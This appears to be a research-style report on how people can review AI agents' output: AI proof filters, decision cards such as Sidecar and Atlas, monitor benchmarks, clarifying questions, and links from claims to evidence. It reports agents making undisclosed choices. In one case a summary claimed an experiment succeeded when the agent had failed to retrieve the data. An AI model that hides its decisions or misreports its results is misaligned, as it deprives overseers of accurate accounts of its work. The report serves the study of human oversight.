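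**attempts read per valid one kept = 1 + (1 − v)(1 − r) / (v(1 − f))**

Here v is the share of attempts that are valid, r is the share of invalid attempts the filter rejects, and f is the share of valid attempts it rejects. With no filter and v at 5%, an expert reads 20 attempts for each valid one. A filter that rejects 80% of the invalid attempts and 5% of the valid ones reduces this to 5.

Nie and colleagues' own filter, OSVerify, builds on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. A language model first splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole proof. A second step judges the suspected errors one at a time as imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the proof invalid, and OSVerify rejects the proof if even one is serious.

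They tested the filter on mathematical problems and withheld the known solutions from it. They used weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. The table gives results for one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, with the false-rejection rate capped at 5%. The reading figures assume that 5% of attempts are valid and that the filter rejects exactly 5% of the valid ones.

| Filter | Invalid attempts rejected, competition problems | Read per valid one | Invalid attempts rejected, research problems | Read per valid one |
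|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Repeated votes by one model | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

If an expert needs an hour to check each proof, the best filter reduces the expert time needed per valid research proof from 20 hours to 8.5. This reduction depends on a well-chosen cut-off for rejecting proofs. Nie and colleagues chose theirs using problems whose answers they knew, and suggest that users estimate one from a small sample. That could be difficult when valid proofs are rare, because mistakenly rejecting just one of 20 known valid proofs already means losing 5% of them.

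The case for filtering is that it scales with computing power, while experts still read everything that passes. It can also find errors that might take people a lot of effort to find. In all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. It also helped resolve three open conjectures, and human experts confirmed the proofs.

Automated review has not yet solved programmers' problem of having too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey and interviews in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Developers also have to evaluate the AI's comments, and 89% check whether they are valid. The survey provides no evidence that AI review eliminates the volume problem,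 though the interviews suggest that developers with too much to review may be the ones who turn to it.

### Errors that the checker shares

Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. How much this matters depends on what happens to the work the checker passes. In Nie and colleagues' design, an expert still reads it, so a missed error wastes the expert's time, but the expert may still catch it. If the company approves such work automatically, a missed error goes straight into use.

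For the travel company, the safer arrangement saves very little labor. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 daily plans are wrong and a checker flags 160 of them, with no false alarms. Reviewing the 840 plans the checker passes would still take about 37 people instead of 44. Filtering saves much less here than in mathematics because most of these plans are right, while nearly every attempt in mathematics is wrong.

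Automatically approving the unflagged plans saves far more reviewing time. If people read only the 160 flagged plans, 7 reviewers are enough, but 40 wrong plans go out unread. This may still be better than having people read every plan in full, since they would miss 80 wrong plans if they caught 60% of them.

Shared blind spots matter most when the company adds a second checker. If the second checker also catches 80% of errors and its misses are unrelated to the first checker's, only 8 wrong plans get through. If it misses exactly the same errors, all 40 get through with approval from both checkers.

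The overlap between checkers lies between these extremes, but the theory doesn't determine where. Nie and colleagues found that asking one model for more votes soon stopped helping, which suggests that the model repeats some of its mistakes however often it votes. But the errors in the OpenAI preprints show that a different search can find what earlier AI checks missed. High agreement with experts, like that of the automated grader for *GDPval*, doesn't establish the amount of overlap either.

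A checker that sees only the request and the result cannot catch some errors, such as the resident rate on the aquarium tickets. A second model, or a hundred votes from the same one, would only have confirmed the price. Only the school knows where its pupils live, so someone there has to see the assumption that they qualify for the resident rate before the agent buys the tickets.

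## How a long response is turned into a few cards

The extractor has to find the resident rate in the plan and put it on a card before anyone at the school can question it. This takes six steps. The extractor gathers the material, lists the choices the request left open, and ranks them. It then writes a card for each of the top few, attaches a source, and stops at a limit.

No later step restores a choice that an earlier step dropped, so coverage is the chance that the extractor lists a wrong choice multiplied by the chance that it then ranks high enough to get a card. If both are 90%, coverage is 81%.

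### Gathering the material

The extractor needs both the request and the full response to tell which choices the request left open. The teacher set the $2,000 budget herself, so it needs no card, but she didn't ask for a behind-the-scenes tour, so that may need one.

The extractor often needs the record of the agent's actions too, because the agent doesn't mention all its choices in the text. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 60 sessions in which people with no training in data visualisation asked ChatGPT for charts. The problems they catalogued included important decisions that ChatGPT did not disclose, such as how it had combined the data. A chart of total profit by film genre can favour a genre simply because it has many films, while a chart of average profit may lead an investor to choose a different genre. An extractor that reads only the commentary may be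 unable to tell whether ChatGPT charted totals or averages, but the code would show which it used.

Sidecar, the panel that Pu and colleagues built, collects the conversation, the agent's reasoning trace, its code and previews of the result. Programming agents often write long files without showing them in full, so Sidecar rebuilds the code from the data arriving in the browser. For video, it samples frames. In the trip plan, the action record might show that the aquarium's price page listed a resident and a non-resident rate, although the plan mentions only one.

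### Listing the open choices

Open choices are hard to spot because agents usually make them and carry on. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57 percentage points, which a user would soon notice. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2 points but compliance fell by 73, so work that looked finished often broke a rule the user had in mind.

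Running the agent several times and comparing the results often fails to reveal open choices. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), language models wrote ten programs for each vaguely described coding task. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and test set, all ten programs did the same thing. Ten trip plans could likewise all use the resident rate.

The extractor can instead ask a language model to look for choices directly. *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026) includes a prompt for doing this with "skills", the written procedures that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The model sorts each decision point into one of three kinds:

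- a check that code or structured data can settle, such as whether the trip's costs add up to less than $2,000
- a judgment among a fixed set of options, such as which ticket rate applies
- open-ended writing, such as the letter to parents

For each judgment, the model lists the options, defines each in one sentence and quotes the passage that supports them. It makes three independent passes, and the results are merged into one list. If each pass found 70% of the choices and the misses were unrelated, three passes would find 97%. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model tends to repeat its oversights. The model also reads the procedure before any agent has followed it, so it can't find choices that arise only during a run.

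An agent can also list its choices for the user before it starts. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a tool that shows decisions, such as what to do about missing values, in an editable list in advance. People in an earlier study for the project noticed such decisions only after the agent had acted on them. For the trip, the list might include "Treat all pupils as state residents", which the teacher could correct before the agent bought anything.

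### Ranking them

A 3,000-word plan can contain dozens of open choices, so the extractor has to decide which ones deserve the teacher's time. A simple rule multiplies three estimates:

**priority = change in the result × chance of disagreement × difficulty of undoing**

The formula is only an illustration, but some research supports each part of it. On how much the result changes, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that AI research agents' answers met users' needs much less well when the question omitted a limit on its scope. Omitting a preference usually did less harm, and the difference was often not statistically significant. An extractor might therefore rank a guess about which pupils are going above a guess about sandwiches.

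The chance of disagreement depends on the reader. One designer who tried Sidecar saw cards about an algorithm in her app, but she had been happy to leave the algorithm to the agent and wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. A software engineer might have wanted to know about the algorithm and been happy to leave the spacing and font to the agent.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of agent action, from R0 to R4, based on how hard the action is to undo. Actions that only read information are R0. An action is R1 if the user can restore the earlier state exactly. The user must have a complete record of that state and the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts, and R3 is the default for destructive changes that stay inside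 a closed system. Sending information to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Changes to the letter to parents are easy to undo while it is a draft, but sending it is R4.

Even this scale leaves a lot to judgment. An AI system proposed most of the ratings for 148 tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed the draft ratings, he agreed with only 75 and moved 67 of the others to a higher class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that an action can do serious harm before anyone makes up for it, so an extractor still needs a separate estimate of how much a choice matters.

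### A choice ranked too low

The table applies the formula to seven of the trip plan's choices. Change and difficulty run from 1 to 5, and all the numbers are invented.

| Choice | Change in the result | Chance of disagreement | Difficulty of undoing | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach for the whole day | 4 | 20% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Date | 5 | 15% | 4 | 3.0 |
| Advance tickets at the resident rate | 3 | 20% | 4 | 2.4 |
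| Lunch | 3 | 30% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Size of supervision groups | 4 | 20% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Behind-the-scenes tour | 2 | 10% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Greeting in the letter | 1 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |

There is only room for five cards, and the tour doesn't get one. The extractor treated it as a pleasant extra that few teachers would refuse and that anyone could cancel by phone. But the teacher knows that the pupil in a wheelchair can't take the tour because of the staircase. With that information, the extractor would score the change at 5 and the chance of disagreement at perhaps 90%. The tour's priority would then rise to 9.0, far above everything else in the plan.

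The extractor could have ranked the tour correctly without any information about this pupil. It estimated how likely a typical teacher is to object to a tour, but it should have estimated the chance that at least one of 50 pupils can't climb the stairs. If 1% of children can't, that chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With a change of 5, the tour's priority is then about 4.0, which is high enough for the first card.

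A sixth card would also have included the tour and taken about ten more seconds to read. This works only because the tour is sixth, and in a longer plan it might have been twentieth.

### Writing the cards and limiting their number

A card for the tour could still fail if it mentioned only a free tour at 11:30, because nothing would remind the teacher of the wheelchair. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, offer a useful model for the wording. For a test of systems that monitor programming agents, they wrote descriptions of decisions that users should check. Each description gives the decision, its effect and what the user needs to confirm. A card for the tour could follow the same pattern:

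> **Tour.** The plan adds a free behind-the-scenes tour at 11:30. The tour goes up a steep staircase and the aquarium lists no lift, so a pupil who can't climb stairs would miss it. Can every pupil manage the stairs?

The same change would improve the ticket card. It combines the advance purchase, the school desk and the resident rate, but only the resident rate is wrong for the school.

The extractor then links the card to the paragraph about the tour and to the aquarium's page. This is easier if it has recorded the source of each passage from the start. Finally, it stops when it reaches a limit on the number of cards, which was five for the trip plan. A fixed limit is simple, but it gives a routine plan as many cards as one full of doubtful choices.

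### How Sidecar chooses its cards

Sidecar's limit changes while the agent works. Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar for waits of a few minutes or less, which are long enough to be annoying but too short for people to start something else. Alongside decision cards, it shows explore cards, which suggest directions the work could still take, such as tracking guests' allergies in the app that organises shared meals.

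A small, fast language model writes the cards, typically in about a second and a half. It doesn't extract decisions until the run has produced a minimum amount of evidence, which reduces the risk of unsupported cards. Until then, Sidecar offers suggestions based on the user's prompt. Each card includes snippets of the supporting material, such as a few lines of code, part of the reasoning trace or a video frame.

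Sidecar can show more cards during longer waits, so a three-minute video job produces more cards than a thirty-second coding job. Pu and colleagues first tried to have a language model predict the length of each wait, but its estimates tended to be too high. Sidecar also shows more cards when the run produces new evidence, and it adjusts the mix of the two kinds of cards based on an estimate of whether the user is exploring ideas or checking the agent's work.

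Sidecar holds back new cards while the user is typing to the agent and retires cards the user has left alone once they become stale. This keeps the panel short, but if Sidecar retires a decision card too early, the choice stays in the finished app and nothing on the screen marks it. Waiting time is also a better guide to how much a person can read than to how many wrong choices a run contains, because an agent can make its worst mistake in the first ten seconds.

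### What happened when people used Sidecar

Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with 16 employees of a large technology company. Each spent about 15 minutes on a task with Sidecar and 15 on a similar one without it. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web apps. The logs cover 119 waits, 63 of them with Sidecar, and the median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

Sidecar showed 54 decisions and 58 suggestions, fewer than two cards per wait. Participants opened 45 of the 112 cards, or 40%. They may have read many of the others, since a short version of each was visible without a click.

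| | Ordinary interface | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention drifted from the task (median, out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed choices the AI made unasked | 5.0 | 6.0 |

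The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, but 16 people are too few to rule out a real improvement. The ratings in those rows are the closest to what a reviewer needs.

The interviews are more encouraging, since six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw from the cards what kind of game the agent was building, realised they might want a different one, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood the agent's work until they saw the finished interface. Catching a wrong choice while the agent is still working avoids rework that a card shown at the end can't prevent.

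However, many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. If the code contained a wrong choice that had no card, they may have been less likely to find it than people using the ordinary interface.

The study can't settle whether that happened, because Pu and colleagues planted no errors, did not score error detection, and did not count how many of the agents' unrequested choices got cards. Participants using the ordinary interface did not have to read the full output, and could shop, text or answer email while they waited. The results therefore show that people stay closer to the agent's work with Sidecar than with nothing to do, but not how cards compare with careful reading. Sidecar also includes a chat window, which 14 of the 16 people used, so the cards may not account for all of the effect.

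### Atlas and runs that last for hours

Some agents work unsupervised for hours. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace for researchers who come back to a finished run. It draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each of the agent's turns has a card that explains what the agent did, why, and how the step was meant to serve the goal. Side branches show the directions the agent postponed or rejected.

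In Atlas, the agent does part of the extractor's job. It is instructed to record its decisions in a set format, including what it focused on, deferred and ruled out. The instructions define a fork as worth raising with the user if a reasonable person could choose differently and the choice has real consequences later in the run. This definition resembles the first two parts of the ranking formula but leaves out how hard the choice is to undo.

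An agent is well placed to record its reasons as it works, but it can report only the choices it identifies as choices. Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers about the agents they already used. One discovered by accident that an agent had capped a sample at 20 instead of 2,000. Another described how one wrong if-statement invalidated an entire experiment. An agent that writes such a line without weighing alternatives is unlikely to list it as a decision.

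Suh and colleagues then asked 14 researchers to review two runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, mostly papers. Both interfaces gave access to the complete record, and participants had 20 minutes to review each run. Participants rated how clearly they could see the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas, compared with 3.8 with the chat window. Their median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas, compared with 12.0 with the chat window.

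Sidecar doubled the median rating for mental demand, while workload was lower with Atlas, probably because the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in the Atlas study had a run to review, whereas people without Sidecar could do something else while they waited. Cards can make reviewing easier, but reviewing with them can still take more effort than not reviewing.

Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a run, which they acknowledge doesn't establish that people verify the work more accurately. In one promising case, from a week of free use by six of the participants, a chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

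### Scoring the cards themselves

UI4A-Bench, a test from Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026), scores cards without asking users. Its cards are interactive panels that a model creates in answer to a request, complete with working buttons, so most of them don't summarise a longer document. For each of 161 requests, software displays the card at the size of a phone screen while an AI agent clicks, types and scrolls. Automatic checks and an AI judge then score five qualities:

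| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Visual quality, such as clear structure and emphasis | 38% |
| Interaction, such as whether buttons work | 20% |
| Task quality, including correct and reliable content | 18% |
| Adherence to constraints, including requirements stated in the request | 16% |
| Whether the card loads and displays without errors | 8% |

These weights suit a test of interface design better than a test of oversight. A card with no marks for task quality and full marks for everything else would still earn 82 out of 100 before the final rescaling, though false content would probably lose some marks for constraints too. Mind Lab's own model, which includes a component trained to produce this kind of card, came first with a final score of 87.8, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 75.9.

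UI4A-Bench checks whether a card addresses the request's explicit requirements. But the teacher's request didn't say where the pupils live, so an attractive ticket card with the resident rate could get full marks. Neither this benchmark nor the Atlas study tests coverage, meaning how many of the choices that matter the extractor finds. That test requires an independent list of those choices.

### A test that comes closer to coverage

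Sun and colleagues built such lists for programming work. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests monitors, language models that read an agent's work and pick out decisions for the user to check. Monitors do the same job as an extractor, except for the final step of making cards.

One part of the benchmark removes 484 requirements from the specifications of 100 programs. The monitor has to find code behaviour that the shortened specifications no longer explain. Its score combines the share of omissions it finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Eight models scored between 0.12 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

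Another part uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something a programming agent had done. The monitor receives only the record of what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it. Monitors pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 61% of sessions, depending on the model and how the record was presented. Organising the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses raised this rate for every model, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

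Extraction was less reliable for longer sessions. When three of the models read the original records, their average hit rate was 67% for the shortest third of sessions and 42% for the longest third. The longest sessions are also where extraction could save a reviewer the most reading.

A hit rate measures coverage only approximately, because a monitor can point to the right evidence and still misinterpret the decision. The test also includes only choices that a user noticed and objected to. It would leave out the session of the teacher who checked the aquarium's price and told the agent to buy, because she would have raised no objection.

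## Showing the options the AI did not take

The teacher's ticket card states the resident rate, but she can object to it only if she thinks of the alternative herself. She has to realise that the aquarium charges other visitors more and remember that some of her pupils live across the border. A different card, no longer than the first, would do part of this work for her:

> **Tickets.** State residents pay $12 and other pupils pay $20. The plan assumes that all 50 pupils are residents, for a total of $708. Each pupil from out of state would add $8.

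(The $20 rate is invented, like the other prices.) To judge this card she needs to know only where her pupils live.

People often fail to think of options they are not shown. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* cites an experiment in which students working alone thought of only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a web agent's work knew it had taken one path among many and wanted to see more of the others.

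An interface needs to display the alternatives as well as record them. In Suh and colleagues' Atlas study, the ordinary interface's log contained the same rejected and postponed directions as the tree. When the tree showed them as branches, eight of the 14 participants treated them as a list of possibilities to come back to.

### Asking, inferring and showing afterwards

An agent that recognises an open choice can ask the user about it or infer the answer from what it knows about her. It can also pick an option, finish the work and show her the alternatives afterwards.

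*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the burden of getting it. If a question has a 10% chance of preventing a $200 mistake, it is worth $20, far more than a minute of the teacher's time. But the paper assumes that every question is equally burdensome to the user, a simplification it acknowledges. Even at a minute each, 30 questions about the trip would take longer than the 21 minutes she needs to review the whole plan.

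Agents are also poor at choosing what to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 130 phone tasks with details missing. The agent could work out some details from a record of the user's past activity, but only the user could supply the others. By default, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for about a quarter of the details that only the user knew. When the researchers added a step for questions before the work began, the model asked for 85% of them, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%.

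It also sent the user 1.37 messages per task, up from 0.24, or about eight extra messages for each additional success. More than half of its individual questions were now unnecessary or repeated. The "user" was another language model, so the study could not measure how much these questions would annoy a person.

The timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in their work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded 40% of the time when the goal was never clarified, and 78% when it was clarified a tenth of the way through. By 70% of the way through, clarifying the goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed valuable until about halfway. When the agents could decide for themselves whether and when to ask, one asked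 on average 43% of the way through, another asked at the midpoint, and a third never asked.

An agent can search for an answer before it interrupts anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for when searching stops being worthwhile:

**chance that the next search succeeds = p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)**

Here p is the chance that the records contain the answer, a is the chance that one search finds it if they do, and k is the number of searches that have already failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the school's files list pupils' addresses, and a search would find them 80% of the time if they do. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 13% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 3% chance, so the agent should soon ask the teacher instead.

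An AI agent with other work to do can lose little time by asking a question early, because it can carry on while it waits. But when several agents share one person, each question can delay the others. Wang and colleagues count delay, searching, interruption and answering as separate burdens. In their simulations, coordinating the agents' questions reduced the total burden by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

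Asking also assumes that the user already has an answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests agents that recommend products to people whose preferences develop during the conversation. GPT-5.2 was right 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, but only 27.7% of the time when other actions were needed to bring out some of them.

Inference spares the user these questions, but a wrong guess goes into the work without her knowledge. With the full activity record, the agents that Ning and colleagues tested got between 62% and 76% of the inferable details right. Agents did much worse in *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026), where they had to infer preferences from screenshots of earlier web sessions. The best agent completed 15.6% of tasks, compared with 82.9% when the researchers told it the relevant preference. The sessions did contain the evidence, since people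 who looked through a sample of them identified the preference 86% of the time. A small model inferred the preferences from only two sessions, so a better method might close some of the gap.

In Ning and colleagues' tests, agents given a longer history asked fewer unnecessary questions but were no better at recognising what only the user could tell them. For example, the teacher's past trips may show that she prefers morning departures, but not where this year's pupils live.

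Showing alternatives after the agent finishes avoids interrupting it and gives people who haven't formed a preference something to react to. OpenAI's rules for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), suggest a simple version for trivial matters, in which the model states an assumption that the user can correct, though this helps only if the user does so.

The research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* often overlooked missing details. When they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. This may be because agents notice only the more serious gaps, and because nobody in the experiment could correct their assumptions. A user who discovers a wrong assumption at the end of a long report has to work out what went wrong and wait for another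 run.

Alternatives take extra computing and reading time, and they come too late if the agent has already acted. For purchases and other actions that are hard to undo, the agent should show the alternatives and wait for approval.

### One result or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether seeing alternatives changes what people conclude from an agent's work. Their display, called an Agentic Path Map, shows the paths an agent could have taken. They tried it on data analysis, where analysts can often defend several approaches to the same data, such as adjusting for different factors or using different statistical models. These choices can change the answer from positive to negative.

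Each of the 48 participants considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, the researchers had an AI agent carry out nine analyses that experts had specified. The participants knew some statistics but not enough to design such a set of analyses themselves.

Every participant saw a single result for one question, always the lowest or highest of nine. For the other question, half the participants saw all nine results and half saw only the lowest, median and highest. The single-result and multiple-result displays both listed the choices behind each analysis, the reasons for them and the code. The single-result display therefore resembled a very thorough card without the alternatives.

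Before and after seeing the results, participants marked the relationship they thought most likely and a range they considered plausible. The researchers then calculated the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far information moves someone's opinion:

**weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed value − initial belief)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the displayed value, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose a participant starts at −1 on some scale, sees a single result of +3 and ends at +2. Her weight of advice is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If she had also seen results of −3 and 0, and had ended at 0 instead, her weight on the +3 would have been 1/4, or 0.25.

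For comparison, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor and 48% of the way towards advice that seemed good. Giving advice a lot of weight isn't always a mistake, because the advice may be good. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat it as overreliance here because the displayed value was at the edge of what experts could defend.

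The table gives their results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much the measurements vary. The researchers treat 0.2 as medium and 0.4 as very large. The brackets contain the range of plausible values.

| Measure | Several results compared with one | Nine results compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.20 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
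| Distance of final belief from the median | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Width of the plausible range | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 0.03 (−0.40 to 0.44) |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 0.18 (−0.42 to 0.74) |
| Mental load from the material | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 (−0.36 to 0.78) |
| Mental load from the display | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.08 (−0.47 to 0.68) |
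| Productive mental effort | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.43) |

Seeing several results lowered the weight of advice by about 0.28 and moved people's final beliefs towards the median. It barely widened the range they considered plausible, even though the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect. Participants also spent about 138 seconds longer on the review and found it more demanding.

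The better interface therefore made evaluation take more effort, mainly because people who saw one result had barely questioned it. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or factor to adjust for. Another ten wanted to change one or the other but didn't say how. Sidecar probably demanded more mental effort for a similar reason.

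Alternatives can also mislead. Several participants looked for the one "correct" analysis, and one chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for everyday use, because the agent's single result was always extreme. If the agent had returned the median, people would have ended up much closer to it even without seeing alternatives. Closeness to the median also doesn't measure correctness, because these questions have no single correct answer. Expert analysts may respond differently from novices, since they can think of more alternatives themselves.

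The weight-of-advice result has its own weaknesses. The task confused some participants, and the researchers departed from their published plan by removing extreme values. An average can also hide different strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. A mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the people adopting it and half ignoring it.

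More importantly, the teacher knows a fact that determines which ticket price is right, whereas the participants had no such knowledge about monkeys or affairs. The study shows that alternatives can make people less attached to one result, but it didn't test whether they help someone recognise the option that fits her own circumstances.

### How many alternatives to show

Showing nine results seems to have added little beyond showing three, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. Every range in the last column of the table includes zero, and most also include effects large enough to matter. Showing three results gives people less to read but doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the researchers had to run all nine analyses to identify the lowest, median and highest results. They could have run only three analyses chosen at random, but those results might have been nearly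 identical.

Other studies suggest that a few options are enough. *One vs. Many* (2024) found that inconsistent AI answers helped readers understand the material, and that the benefit was clearest when they read two. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that designers judged less well when they saw many options. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), however, showing several answers had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought the system was. Some participants compared the answers to check them, but one took disagreement as a sign that the system knew more.

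The number of possible plans also grows much faster than the number of choices. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who can either describe what she wants in detail or look through a longer list. In one version of the model, the best length for the list grows exponentially with the number of product features that matter. Five choices in the trip plan with three options each would produce 3⁵, or 243, different plans. Five cards with two alternatives each would show the same options with only ten additions.

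Separate cards are much shorter, but they don't show how choices combine. A later lunch may work only with a later coach, and the teacher wouldn't see this from either card alone. An Agentic Path Map shows combinations because each column is a complete analysis.

The order of the options also matters. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends showing a few diverse options, with the most likely one first and the differences highlighted. It also suggests selecting the first option by default in some cases, so that people can finish without reading the rest. A default would be convenient for choosing sandwiches, but on the ticket card it could let the teacher accept the resident rate without considering the other price.

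The extra time can be worth paying for. At the teacher's assumed wage of $1 a minute, 138 seconds costs $2.30. Suppose one plan in five contains a wrong choice. If missing it costs $1,000, the alternatives pay for themselves when they help her catch about one more wrong choice in every hundred. If missing it costs only $80, they would have to help her catch about 14 more in every hundred. Adding 138 seconds to each of the five cards would increase her review from 5 minutes to 16.5, close to the 21 minutes for the full plan. Alternatives that take this long to compare should go only on the cards where a mistake would be expensive. The second ticket price takes a few seconds to read and could go on the card regardless.

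## Linking cards to evidence and speeding up the full text

The ticket card with both prices helps the teacher only if the prices are right. A language model wrote the card from a plan that an agent had based on the aquarium's website. The model may have misstated the plan, the agent may have misread the website, or the website may be out of date. The teacher can't tell from the card alone whether a price is wrong, so the prices still need to be checked.

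The teacher could search the aquarium's website for the price page, but if every card took that long to check, she might as well read the plan. Designers have tried several ways to make checking faster.

### Links to the exact source

The most precise links lead to a single value. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method that creates these links as the text is written. A language model receives a table of data in which every entry has a name. Where it would normally write "$12", it writes the name of the entry, such as "resident pupil price". A simple program then replaces the name with the value from the table. The reader sees ordinary text and can hover over the number to see which entry it came from. The model can't mistype the value, though it can still pick the wrong entry.

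In a test on 20 basketball reports written from match statistics, more than 99% of the links led to the right entry. The researchers also tried adding links after the text was written, by searching it for values that appeared in the table. Fewer than half of those links were right, probably because the same number often appears more than once in a table of statistics.

Sixty people then checked reports, some of which contained an error that the researchers had introduced by swapping one statistic for another of nearly the same size. With links, people took 20% less time on average and were just as likely to find the errors, so the review cost less. But they also felt 5% more confident, although they were no more accurate.

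The words around a linked number can still be wrong. If a card read "Every pupil pays $12" and the number linked to the resident price, the number and the link would be correct, but the card would wrongly apply that price to nonresidents. The teacher would notice the mistake only if she hovered over the number and saw the word "resident".

Much of the evidence for a card is prose, so the designer must decide how much to show. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes BLIP, a tool that tries to show only the passages an answer depends on. Its eight test users thought it showed the right amount 82% of the time. Some passages were too short, such as one that listed a police officer under "Use of force details" without making clear whether he had used force. Others were so long that users wanted the important words highlighted.

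A working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that AI research agents became less accurate when they searched more deeply, while surface measures of their citations stayed stable. Ordinary citations also don't help readers decide where to start checking. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the links in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM give access to sources but don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong.

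More detailed links to evidence may lower people's trust in an AI answer without changing what they do with it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that splits an AI answer into claims and compares them with the evidence in scientific papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI's text less than when it had ordinary citations, but edited it in much the same way. Lower trust does not reduce overreliance unless people also accept less of what the AI writes. The researchers valued the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, slow loading and a complicated interface hindered them.

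### Evidence without a verdict

If the ticket card had a green tick and the words "Price verified", the teacher would have less reason to open the source, even if the tick was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises this concern about raters, who might always defer to the AI if they are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of an AI's work to show. The researchers' fact-checking model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web and selects word-for-word quotes. It then explains what the quotes imply about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as its confidence.

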